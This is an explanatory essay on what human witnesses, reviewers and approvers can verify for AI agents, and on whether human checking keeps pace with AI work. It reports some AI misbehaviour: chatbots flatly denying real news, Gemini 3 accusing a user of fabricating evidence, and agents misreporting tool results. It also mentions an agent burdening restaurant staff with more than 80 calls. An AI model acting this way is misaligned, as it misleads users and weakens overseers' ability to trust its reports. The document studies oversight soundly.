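# Humans as witnesses and validators for AI systems: what people can verify and what they cannot

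## What is a human in the loop, and what can a model not observe?

A "human in the loop" is a person who supplies information, checks output or gives approval before an AI system's work takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person had a different job in each field. Someone using an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps with little direction, now tends to have all of those jobs.

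In aviation, the pilot supervises while the autopilot flies, and takes over when something goes wrong. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that as the machine handles more, the operator becomes less practised and less aware, and so is least ready when they have to take over. She called this an irony of automation.

In weapons systems, the person in the loop holds authority. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, defines the military terms by what the user controls. A user in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a user on the loop controls only its planning. Engineers in other fields define the terms a little differently. In IEEE's *Human In The Loop*, a person on the loop monitors a system and steps in only when there is an exception. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026)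 notes that the White House uses the phrase "human in the loop" in US nuclear policy, but a magazine article in Providence (2024) argued that the Defense Department had never made a human in the loop a general requirement. Much of the difficulty is the shortage of time. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had never heard anyone advocate letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, or object to AI intercepting inbound missiles, and that there is a large grey area between the two.

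With machine learning, people also began to prepare the material a model learns from. They select and label data, and they score a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Their labels then serve as ground truth, the fact or agreed label used to check a claim, though an agreed label can differ from the fact.

### Witness, reviewer, approver

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to pay its contractors. A roofer bills the association for replacing slipped slates on a house. Before paying, the agent must find out whether the roofer did the repair.

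A witness is someone who had direct access to an event and reports it, such as the roofer who was present for the repair or the tenant who heard the hammering. A reviewer judges whether an AI system's output or proposed action is correct or acceptable. Here, a clerk at the association does this by comparing the agent's conclusion, "repair complete, pay in full", with the file. The manager who then releases the payment is an approver, whose consent authorizes it and who may never have seen the roof or opened the file. A validator is anyone whose confirmation a system relies on, whether as witness or reviewer.

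One person can do all of these jobs, which is how they get confused. If the clerk ticks a box marked "verified" after reading the paperwork, and the agent stores the tick as proof that the roof is sound, the agent has mistaken a judgement about documents for an observation of the roof. Approval is even weaker evidence, especially when people face so many requests that they stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue. Axios describes an early demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent that booked restaurants and bought tickets but handed control to the user for login and payment details. A user who enters a card number has agreed to pay, but has not verified anything about the restaurant.

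The clerk works under partial observability, which means seeing only some of what bears on the judgement. Even a clerk who can see the whole file may find the work too long or too technical to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. These methods address the difficulty of judging the work. Whether they can also supply a fact that no witness has reported is a separate question.

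### How an event reaches a model

A language model works on text, images and numbers that it receives through some channel. The observation gap is the difference between what happened and what has reached the model as data. One argument that people will remain valuable is based on this gap, which arises differently in each channel.

A model learns from material collected up to a training cutoff, and later events do not change it until its developer trains it again. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that developers publish a cutoff to warn users when answers may become unreliable, and that the real cutoff can fall a few months later. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating real cutoffs, found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, and that a model may give too early a date while also making up events from long after its training ended.

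A model can also fail to apply a change that its training data covers. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 still gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a bare date to the question raised that to as much as 100% for some models. Putting today's date in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, did much less. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68–100% of the time. That last test was added afterward and used 80 addresses and single runs, so the range is rough, but the gap is large. If the housing association's roof were in the old Bến Nghé ward of Ho Chi Minh City, an invoice made out to Sài Gòn ward would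 be correct, but an agent using the old map could reject it as being for the wrong building.

The usual remedy for a training cutoff is to search the web or a store of documents and give the model the results before it answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. The four best got over 90% right. In a separate comparison, switching search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Scores were 16–17 points lower in a one-day check with free answers, so the multiple-choice results somewhat overstate how well the systems do.

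Most of the errors arose in the search. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% followed a search that found nothing adequate, and 32.7% came from a source on the right topic with different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, but the model used the 10–12% figure from English-language sources. In another 8.2% of errors, the model had the right evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues measured whether answers agreed with the facts in BBC articles and did not independently verify those facts.

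Retrieved text can also be false, and the evidence is mixed on how well models handle it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it published its own checks. State propaganda may be easier to debunk because it tends to attract rebuttals that a search can find, but that cannot explain the errors models made after Full Fact's checks were online.

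A tool output is what another program returns when an agent calls it. For the roof, the contractor's job system might return the word "complete". Someone pressed a button to enter that word, perhaps from an office at the end of the month. The agent can also add its own errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe tool hallucination, in which agents invent tools, call real ones with the wrong settings, or misreport the result.

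Sensor feeds look more like observation, and for some purposes they are. A damp sensor in the loft can detect moisture without anyone reporting it. But a sensor can drift, fail or be in the wrong corner, and a dry reading after two weeks without rain doesn't rule out a hole in the roof. In a famous case from 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* notes that he had the power to override the system and asks whether anyone would today. Petrov reviewed the false reading well, but he was not a witness, because he could not see the launch sites either.

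User reports can mislead a model even when the user is honest. Suzgun and colleagues added small false premises to their questions, of the kind a person might introduce by misremembering. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions fell to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A model can also reject a report that is true. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that it was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* reports that the model kept insisting it was 2024, the year its training data ended. He showed it news articles and images, and by his account in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it accused him of generating them with AI. He then noticed that its search function was off. Without another source to check against, a model has little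 basis for judging whether a user is right.

### A capture that "didn't happen"

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and said that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026, Associated Press). Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), written by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes ChatGPT as replying, "That didn't happen." That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and attributed contrary claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

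*Wired* treated this as normal for a model with a cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed, and its evidence is fairly good. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the routing, the automatic decision about whether a question needs a search. Far more coverage could also have appeared in those two days, but usable reports were already available when ChatGPT first answered. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google handled the same news correctly that morning. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later and found the error gone. He supposed that OpenAI had patched it, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did or whether the routing happened to trigger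 a search that time.

Retrieval changed the answer but presumably not the model, which may give the old answer again the next time a search fails to start. Answers can also be wrong when a system does search. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that, a day after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Perplexity's account on X stated that he was "still alive".

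A search returns other people's reports, both good and bad. Some viral pictures of the events in Venezuela were fake. PolitiFact traced one, which showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, to an X user who said he had made it with AI. In the authentic pictures, Maduro's escorts wore no fatigues. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that other images were also made with AI. A chatbot that relied on these fakes would have been right that Maduro was captured, but its evidence would have been worthless.

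### Invoice, photograph, inspection

The agent can infer from the roofer's invoice that someone is claiming payment for a stated number of slates at a stated address. It can check that the company exists, that the association ordered the work, that the quantity fits the damage and that nobody has billed the job before. These checks catch careless fraud and honest mistakes, but they do little against a tidy invoice for work that was never done. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 of every 100 finished jobs produce a tidy invoice, and so do 80 of every 100 jobs that were billed but never done. A tidy invoice then multiplies the odds that the work was done by 95/80, or about 1.2, so the agent learns almost nothing from it.

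A photograph of new slates can be stronger evidence, because it is harder to produce without doing the work. If 90 of 100 finished jobs yield a convincing picture and only 10 of 100 jobs that were never done yield one, the picture multiplies by nine the odds that the job was finished. Image generators make convincing fakes easier to produce. If they raise the 10 to 45, the picture only doubles the odds. Even a genuine photograph doesn't establish which house it shows or when it was taken, and it cannot show whether the slates are firmly fixed or what lies beneath them.

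So somebody has to go and look. A surveyor on a ladder can tug at the slates, check the lead around the chimney and run a hose over the repair while a colleague watches from the loft. These checks establish whether the roof now has sound new slates that keep the water out, but not who fitted them. The surveyor learns this firsthand, while the agent gets a few typed lines and perhaps more photographs. For the agent, the inspection is another report, worth more than the others because the surveyor was on the roof.

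The table sorts such facts by who can observe them. Here, a model can observe a fact if it receives the fact as data it can use, and a person can observe a fact if someone could perceive it with ordinary senses in the time available.

| | A person can observe it | A person cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can observe it** | The sum and address on the invoice | The humidity in a sealed roof space at three in the morning, which a sensor records |
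| **The model cannot observe it** | A slate that shifts under the surveyor's hand | The moment a slate first slipped, on an empty house with no camera |

Facts can move between these cells. A camera on the scaffolding would have let the agent observe much of the repair. The felt under the slates was visible on the morning of the job, but by evening no one could inspect it without stripping the roof again, so an association that cares about the felt has to send its surveyor that morning. No one saw the slate slip, so the surveyor or the agent could only guess the date from weather records and the spread of the damp.

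## Why might people remain valuable as witnesses?

Once the slates are back on, perhaps only the roofer knows whether he laid new felt beneath them. If the contract includes new felt, the housing association's agent needs to know too, and everything in its file about the felt comes from him. Cases like this support an argument that AI systems will go on needing people, however capable those systems become:

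1. Some decisions depend on events, meaning what happened in a particular place at a particular time.
2. Some of those events reach a model only through people.
3. Better reasoning cannot replace a missing observation.
4. So, for those decisions, people who were present hold something the model needs.

The first premise does not apply to many tasks. An agent can check a sum or run a program without knowing about any event outside the computer. Even when an event is relevant, a report of it is valuable only if it could change the decision. For example, if the association would pay the full bill with or without new felt, its agent does not need a witness.

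The second premise depends on what equipment is in place. *HomeLoop* (2026) is a simulated house for testing AI agents that help at home. The agent knows the house only through device readings, wearables, fixed cameras and a robot. Under the simulation's rules, it detects a person in a picture only if the person takes up at least 100 pixels, is at least 30% unobstructed and is in good enough light. It therefore misses someone lying in a dark room, whom a neighbour with a torch would find. Those thresholds are design choices, so this is an illustration, not evidence about real homes. A thermal camera would also find the person, so whether the premise is true can vary from house to house.

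### Two histories, one set of data

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose the roofer either laid new felt before the slates (history A) or put the slates straight over the torn old felt (history B). In both histories, he sent the same invoice and the same photograph of the finished slates, and the job system returned "complete". The damp sensor in the loft also gives the same reading, because the weather has been dry.

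Call everything the agent has received D. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the earlier odds for the invoice and the photograph, compares the two histories:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both histories were equally likely to produce D, the first ratio on the right is 1, and reading the file doesn't change the agent's odds. If nine roofers in ten lay the felt they bill for, the agent can reasonably be 90% confident, but it will be just as confident about every house with a file like this one, including the houses with torn felt.

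A cleverer way of guessing doesn't help. If the agent answers "new felt" with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in history A and *p* in history B. These add up to 1 whatever *p* is, so lowering one error probability raises the other by the same amount. The same is true for a far more intelligent agent with the same file.

A better reasoner can find differences in the data that others missed. The new slates might sit a few millimetres higher in the photograph, or the job might have taken forty minutes, which is too short for laying new felt. In that case the histories did not leave identical data after all. People disagree about how much a very capable reasoner could find this way. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the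 third frame.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disagreed, because the same frames could have come from a camera on a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate. Two apples attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Apples falling side by side therefore do not visibly move towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in the eighteenth century, but he had to make a new observation, using a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal had also tricked the reader, because the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

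Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that a program that simulates relativity is quite short, so a reasoner that favours simple explanations might rank it highly among the programs that fit the video. He also claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the theory, not that it would settle on it. This reply works for laws of nature, which are the same everywhere and may be simple, but not for what a roofer did on a Tuesday. The two possible histories of the felt are about equally simple, so favouring simple explanations wouldn't help the agent choose between them, even if Yudkowsky is right about the apple.

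*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes agents that reasoned without error but still needed information. They had to choose suppliers, and could either search for a missing requirement or wait to ask a person. They made all 640 choices correctly, so the differences in cost came from how they coordinated their searches and questions. When a search was expensive and worked only 24% of the time, an agent working alone did better to wait for the person. When several agents shared one person, they had a reason to search more and ask less, because each successful search left the person free for another agent's question. The best policy cut the questions from 4.0 to 3.0 per batch.

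### The "Human API"

Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, worries about what companies will build on AI systems' need for human witnesses. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, published in March 2026, describes people acting as sensors, verifiers and bearers of liability for AI agents. For example, a driver photographs a dented car so that an insurer's agent can start a claim. A manager confirms the candidate a hiring agent ranked first, and then faces any discrimination claim.

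An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program can make of another. Bhatt uses "Human API" for the set of requests an agent can make of a person, such as listening for a dripping tap or checking whether a wound is healing. Each request takes some of the person's time, attention or privacy. Most requests are small, but they add up, and they tend to go to whoever answers fastest. Some go to people who never agreed to take part. Bhatt mentions a report that one user's agent called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients.

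The people in Bhatt's examples contribute different things. A patient whom an agent sends for an MRI scan is not a witness, because the scanner makes the observation. Someone who coughs into a phone supplies a sound, which the microphone records. But a diner who reports how a meal tastes, or a senior nurse who judges whether a colleague can take on another complex case, supplies their own perception. This difference affects how long each job will last. A fixed camera could replace the driver who photographs a car much sooner than any device could replace the nurse.

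RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, gives some idea of the demand for human witnesses. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026, after building it with AI tools in a day and a half. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the site was probably a joke but pointed to a real limit of AI systems. The company's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, says customers can send someone to inspect a storefront or document an event. They specify what proof they want and release the payment after reviewing it.

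Far more people have offered to work than agents have offered to hire. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reports that soon after the launch, the site showed 81 agents posting jobs and over 160,000 people offering to work. The company now claims more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile is easy to make and may never lead to a job.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) is the most careful study of what customers want. It covers 779 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required some action in the physical world and 37.1% included a request for a photograph. Most of the demand did not appear to come from agents, since 676 listings were labelled "human" and only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Physical action was required in 75.0% of the agent listings and 44.7% of the human ones, as we would expect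 from the witness argument. But the agent listings came from only 20 account names, and 30 of the listings were in a single category, research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

Nobody outside the company can verify the labels that mark customers as humans or agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings in February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, yet 300 of the 303 were labeled "human". Some customers may have been mislabeled agents, although people can use those channels too. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In October, Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try out the site, paid someone in Budapest $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

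RentAHuman therefore shows that people will do this work and that software can arrange it, but it is weak evidence that agents already need many witnesses. The company expects that they will. In its profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, it predicts that AI will create more human work, though it has an obvious interest in that being true.

### Access, authority and answerability

Access to events is one reason to keep people involved, but people also have authority over their own preferences and can be held answerable for what they certify. Suppose the tenant under the leaking roof heard no hammering on Tuesday. She has evidence about an event, which a microphone could also have supplied. But if the association wants to put scaffolding in her garden during her exams, only she has the authority to say whether she minds. If the surveyor signs a certificate that the roof is sound and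 it isn't, the association can sue the surveyor or report them to a professional body, even if a machine could have inspected the roof more accurately.

These grounds can support quite different conclusions about who should be involved. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind rely on authority in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They argue that people will be needed to confirm that AI systems act in line with human values, because those values change and because people are "definitionally more accurate" about them than any AI.

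A commenter on the post objected that people's answers don't directly reveal an underlying truth. People answer differently in different settings, and they may reject their own answer when asked to reflect on it, or prefer the result of an entirely non-human process. The commenter argued that these conflicts would be paradoxes if people were right by definition. Bridgers and her co-authors conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, since a value that no person holds is not a human value, and that this information can be hard to get from them. The commenter agreed on those points.

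The commenter and the authors still disagreed about whether AI systems would have to ask people. The commenter pointed out that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its decision. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not have to meet. The authors answered that establishing the predictions' accuracy would first require human input, and that values might drift afterwards.

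Both sides have a point, as the scaffolding example shows. An AI that knew the tenant well might predict her answer a month ahead better than she could. For planning, that prediction may be as good as asking her. But a correct prediction that she would say yes does not give anyone permission to enter her garden. She gives permission by saying yes, and she remains free to say no. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need to ask people what they want, but not the need to get their consent.

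In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) draws a similar line between people and machines. He expects AI eventually to beat people at decisions based on fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. He thinks people will keep the decisions that depend on values, such as immigration policy or how to weigh one person's right to play music against another's right to quiet. He uses chess as his model, where computers overtook the best players in the 1990s, then for some years a person and a computer together could beat either alone, and now the best computer wins on its own.

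Chess is a poor guide to witnesses because both players can see the whole board, so the computer never needs a person to tell it where the pieces are. Schneier may be right that AI will read a scan better than any doctor, but the patient still has to have the scan, and may have to say when the pain began. His essay is about who should judge the facts once they are available. The witness argument is about how the facts become available, which the essay leaves open.

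Readers of his blog drew the line between fact and value less sharply than he did. One pointed out that even if self-driving cars killed fewer people than human drivers, a society that knew this could still find the deaths they caused harder to accept. Another remarked that human judgement depends on the weather and on whether the judge has had lunch. That is a fair criticism of people as judges but a weaker one of their authority, since citizens can be entitled to decide their immigration policy even if they decide badly.

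In a short post on the Alignment Forum, AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery argues that people who predict widespread automation underestimate how useful human experts will remain for oversight, auditing, accountability and setting strategy. She thinks people will recognise that alignment and reliability depend on keeping humans in the loop, and that this recognition will create demand for experts who can supervise AI systems.

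A commenter on the post agreed that these are jobs, but pointed out that AI might do them better from the start. When farm work disappeared, people moved into new jobs that machines could not yet do, but this time there may be no such period. The commenter added that even an AI with bad aims might do the work well, because doing so served its purposes. The objection is strong against oversight and auditing as skilled work, because an expert who is worse than the AI at finding errors adds little by looking for them. It is weaker against accountability, because a court cannot fine or imprison an AI auditor, even one that finds every error in a company's accounts.

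That may not give people a lasting role, because the law could hold the company responsible instead. For now the law has gaps. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that when an agent hires a worker on RentAHuman, no legal system recognises the hiring party as a person. The blogger evrim expects companies to put people between AI models and real decisions partly for this reason, and fears that those people will be convenient to blame when something goes wrong.

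Bhatt sees the same motive in Operator leaving payment to the user. The example is weak evidence, because keeping card details away from an agent is also sensible security. But the worry is sound. A person can be held answerable without knowing anything, so a company can arrange for someone to take the blame for a decision that person could not check.

### Cameras, wages and control

If people are valuable because they have access to events, they become less valuable whenever a machine gets the same access. Some people are now helping machines get it. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, reports that a staffing app known for line cooks was paying people to wear cameras as they worked, because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. RentAHuman also collects data for robotics companies. A worker who photographs kitchens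 for agents this year may be training a robot that will later look around kitchens itself, though nobody knows how soon such robots will be common.

Bhatt accepts that robots and wearables may close parts of the gap but says, without offering evidence, that what agents need to know will grow faster than the hardware. Two other things slow the loss of people's advantage in access. A camera that the association installs tomorrow cannot record what the roofer did last Tuesday, so existing witnesses remain valuable for past events that were not recorded. People can also refuse to have cameras. In *HomeLoop*, overriding a camera's privacy mode adds 5 or 10 to the cost of taking a picture, compared with a cost of 1 for reading a device. A real household might not allow the override at all, and the people who live there would then remain the only witnesses to much of what happens indoors.

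Even a witness whom no machine can replace may earn very little. Her report is worth no more than the improvement it makes to a decision. Suppose the roofing felt costs £300, one roofer in ten bills for felt he did not lay, and overpaying is the only harm. An association that always pays then loses £30 per job on average, so even a perfectly reliable witness is worth at most £30 a job. Competition can push the price lower when the work takes no skill, and the tenant needs no training to notice that she heard no hammering. Mehta and Deshkumar found that listings on RentAHuman in February offered a median of $25 per worker and drew a median of 29 applications, with 37.5% offering under $10. Many of those jobs did not involve witnessing, and the figures are offers, not earnings, but they suggest that few people can charge much for looking at something when anyone nearby could do it. Economic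 models that treat human verification as a scarce resource are a better fit for the surveyor, who is paid for knowing where to look as well as for being there.

A witness may also have no control. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes choosing how to sense from doing the sensing. A person operating a robot remotely chooses what to look at, and the robot does the looking. When an agent sends a person to take a photograph, these roles are reversed. Bhatt writes that a clinician who signs off a treatment plan is exercising authority, but one whom the software prompts to check for a fever is "functioning as a thermometer." He warns that people are moving from being in the loop to being on call, where they still answer the system's questions but no longer direct what it does.

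Being needed can give people bargaining power. The roofer has some because only he saw the felt, so he can refuse to talk or ask for something in return. A passer-by competing with 29 others for a job has no such power. This does not show that agents are in charge of such people. Liteplo says there is usually a person behind the listing, and Bhatt himself says that whoever controls the agent gains power. His proposals, which include a limit on how often an agent may query people, are therefore rules for those who build and run agents.

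To check the felt, the association could send its surveyor, with authority to lift any slate and withhold the payment. Or its agent could hire whoever is nearest to lift one slate and photograph what is under it. Either person would be a witness to the state of the felt. But if the felt looked new and the timbers beside it looked rotten, only the surveyor would be free to inspect the timbers.

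## Is human checking becoming scarcer than AI work?

A surveyor can inspect perhaps four roofs in a day, while the housing association's agent can process thousands of repair bills. As the agent takes on more work, the association has to hire more surveyors, keep its roofers waiting for their money, or pay for repairs that nobody has inspected. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the same problem across the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. They argue that once AI does most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify. By "verification" they mean checking results, auditing how agents behaved and taking responsibility for the outcome, which covers the jobs of witness, reviewer and approver.

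### What a check costs

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

c_A = H / [K × (A + P)]

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. A firm automates a task when c_A is less than the human wage.

The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t_fb / S

where w is the checker's wage, t_fb is the delay until the truth shows, and S is the checker's experience. The delay is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if the inspection takes an hour, because whoever approves the work is answerable until the result is in. They divide by experience because an expert can often foresee how the work will turn out.

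Suppose the wage is 100, the checker's experience is 2, and three tasks have delays of 1, 4 and 40. Checking them costs 50, 200 and 2,000. A firm that will pay up to 300 per check will verify only the first two.

Suppose the firm hires someone with twice the experience, who charges 250. The costs become 62.5, 250 and 2,500. Checking is faster but 25% more expensive. The budget of 300 still covers two tasks, but a budget of 225, which used to cover both, now covers only one. Checking becomes more expensive whenever wages rise faster than experience, which Catalini and colleagues expect to happen with the most sought-after experts.

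The budget depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a fault in the slowest task would do 3,000 worth of damage on average, but the firm would bear only a tenth of it. The firm then has no reason to pay more than 300 for a check. If the law made it bear the whole loss, it would pay 2,000 for a check that reliably prevented the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms want more checking.

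The formula implies that a surveyor with an experience of 80 could check even the slowest task for just 50 at the original wage, which is hard to accept. That might be reasonable for judging how long a repair will last, but experience can't replace a missing observation, such as whether there is new felt under the slates. Getting the evidence sooner is what makes that check cheaper. Running a hose over the roof saves waiting for a storm, and someone who watched the roofer lay the felt can settle in a minute what might otherwise take years to show. Both reduce t_fb in the formula, so the model can account for witnesses.

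### Four zones and a gap

The two costs divide all tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from the housing association.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching an invoice to a work order | Runaway risk zone: predicting which roofs will fail in twenty years |
| **Too expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: laying slates on an old roof | Pure tacit zone: winning back tenants' trust after years of bad repairs |

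The paper's main concern is the runaway risk zone. An agent can produce a twenty-year forecast for every roof in an afternoon. The association may be tempted to use it because it looks professional and costs almost nothing, but if the forecast is poor, the association will find out only when the roofs leak.

In the model, m_A is the share of all tasks in the economy that are cheap to automate, and m_H is the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share, s_v, consists of tasks that meet both conditions. The "measurability gap" is m_A − m_H, which the authors describe as the central risk in the economy.

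The gap can be misleading because it doesn't measure whether people can check the same tasks that AI can do. Suppose there are ten tasks, AI can cheaply do tasks 1 to 5, and people can afford to check only tasks 6 to 10. Then m_A and m_H are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, but nobody can afford to check any of the AI's work. The gap would also be zero if people could afford to check only tasks 1 to 5, and then they could check all of it.

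Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap can be negative, and that the danger comes instead from m_A − s_v, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. For the ten tasks above, this share is 0.5. They keep the gap because they expect AI to automate nearly everything eventually. Once m_A reaches 1, every task that people can check is also automated, so the two measures are equal.

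The choice matters before then because the drift term in the paper's equation for how far agents drift from what people want includes only the positive part of the gap. The equation therefore gives zero drift for the ten tasks, even though all of the automated work goes unchecked. Replacing the positive part of the gap with m_A − s_v would fix this.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

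Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of experienced checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, often in junior jobs that AI can now do more cheaply. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. If firms stop hiring juniors, they will later run out of seniors, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop.

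In the simplest version of the model, experience changes at the rate

T_m + T_sim − d × S

where T_m is the share of time people spend on ordinary work that can be measured, T_sim is the share they spend practising in simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at (T_m + T_sim) / d.

Suppose d is 0.1 and people spend 0.2 of their time on ordinary work and none in simulations. Experience settles at 2, as in the first example. If AI takes over half the ordinary work, experience settles at 1. At the same wage, the three checks then cost 100, 400 and 4,000, and the budget of 300 covers only the first. Spending 0.1 of their time in simulations would bring people's experience back to 2.

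This equation leaves out what people learn by checking. In the model, a surveyor who inspects roofs all year learns nothing from it, which seems too pessimistic, particularly if the surveyor later hears which roofs leaked. The equation also treats an hour in a simulation as equal to an hour of real work, which may be too optimistic. A fuller version allows for poor simulations, but the paper gives no estimate of how good real ones are.

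There is some evidence for the first step of the argument, the loss of junior jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where people mostly used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. This doesn't yet establish a shortage of senior checkers, which would take years to appear, and firms could still train people in other ways.

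Experts may also help to automate their own jobs. When the surveyor marks up a photograph to explain why a repair will fail, the association gains a training example for a future model. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. If one surveyor refused, another would probably take the fee.

The curse's overall effect is uncertain because records of past failures also help people check work. The paper lists incident registers and audited logs among the things that shorten t_fb. The surveyor's notes could therefore make both automation and checking cheaper. Which cost would fall faster is an empirical question, and the paper's core model leaves out this feedback.

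### Pull requests at one company

The model is theoretical and uncalibrated, meaning that its numbers are not fitted to real data. It takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and its graphs use illustrative values. Part of the result follows from the set-up, because computing power appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost of a human check. If computing power grows without limit and nothing else changes, AI must end up doing everything while people can check no more than before. The equations can't show whether real firms are heading that way.

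Software firms offer useful evidence because their developers already use AI heavily and the firms keep records of who checked what. Developers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

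They roughly managed it by April 2026. The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The way the company checked code changed a great deal:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
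| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share. By rough arithmetic, 68% of 3.1 times as many pull requests is about 2.4 times the original number of human reviews. The number with a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI work grew much faster than human checking, and the company left the difference to automated review.

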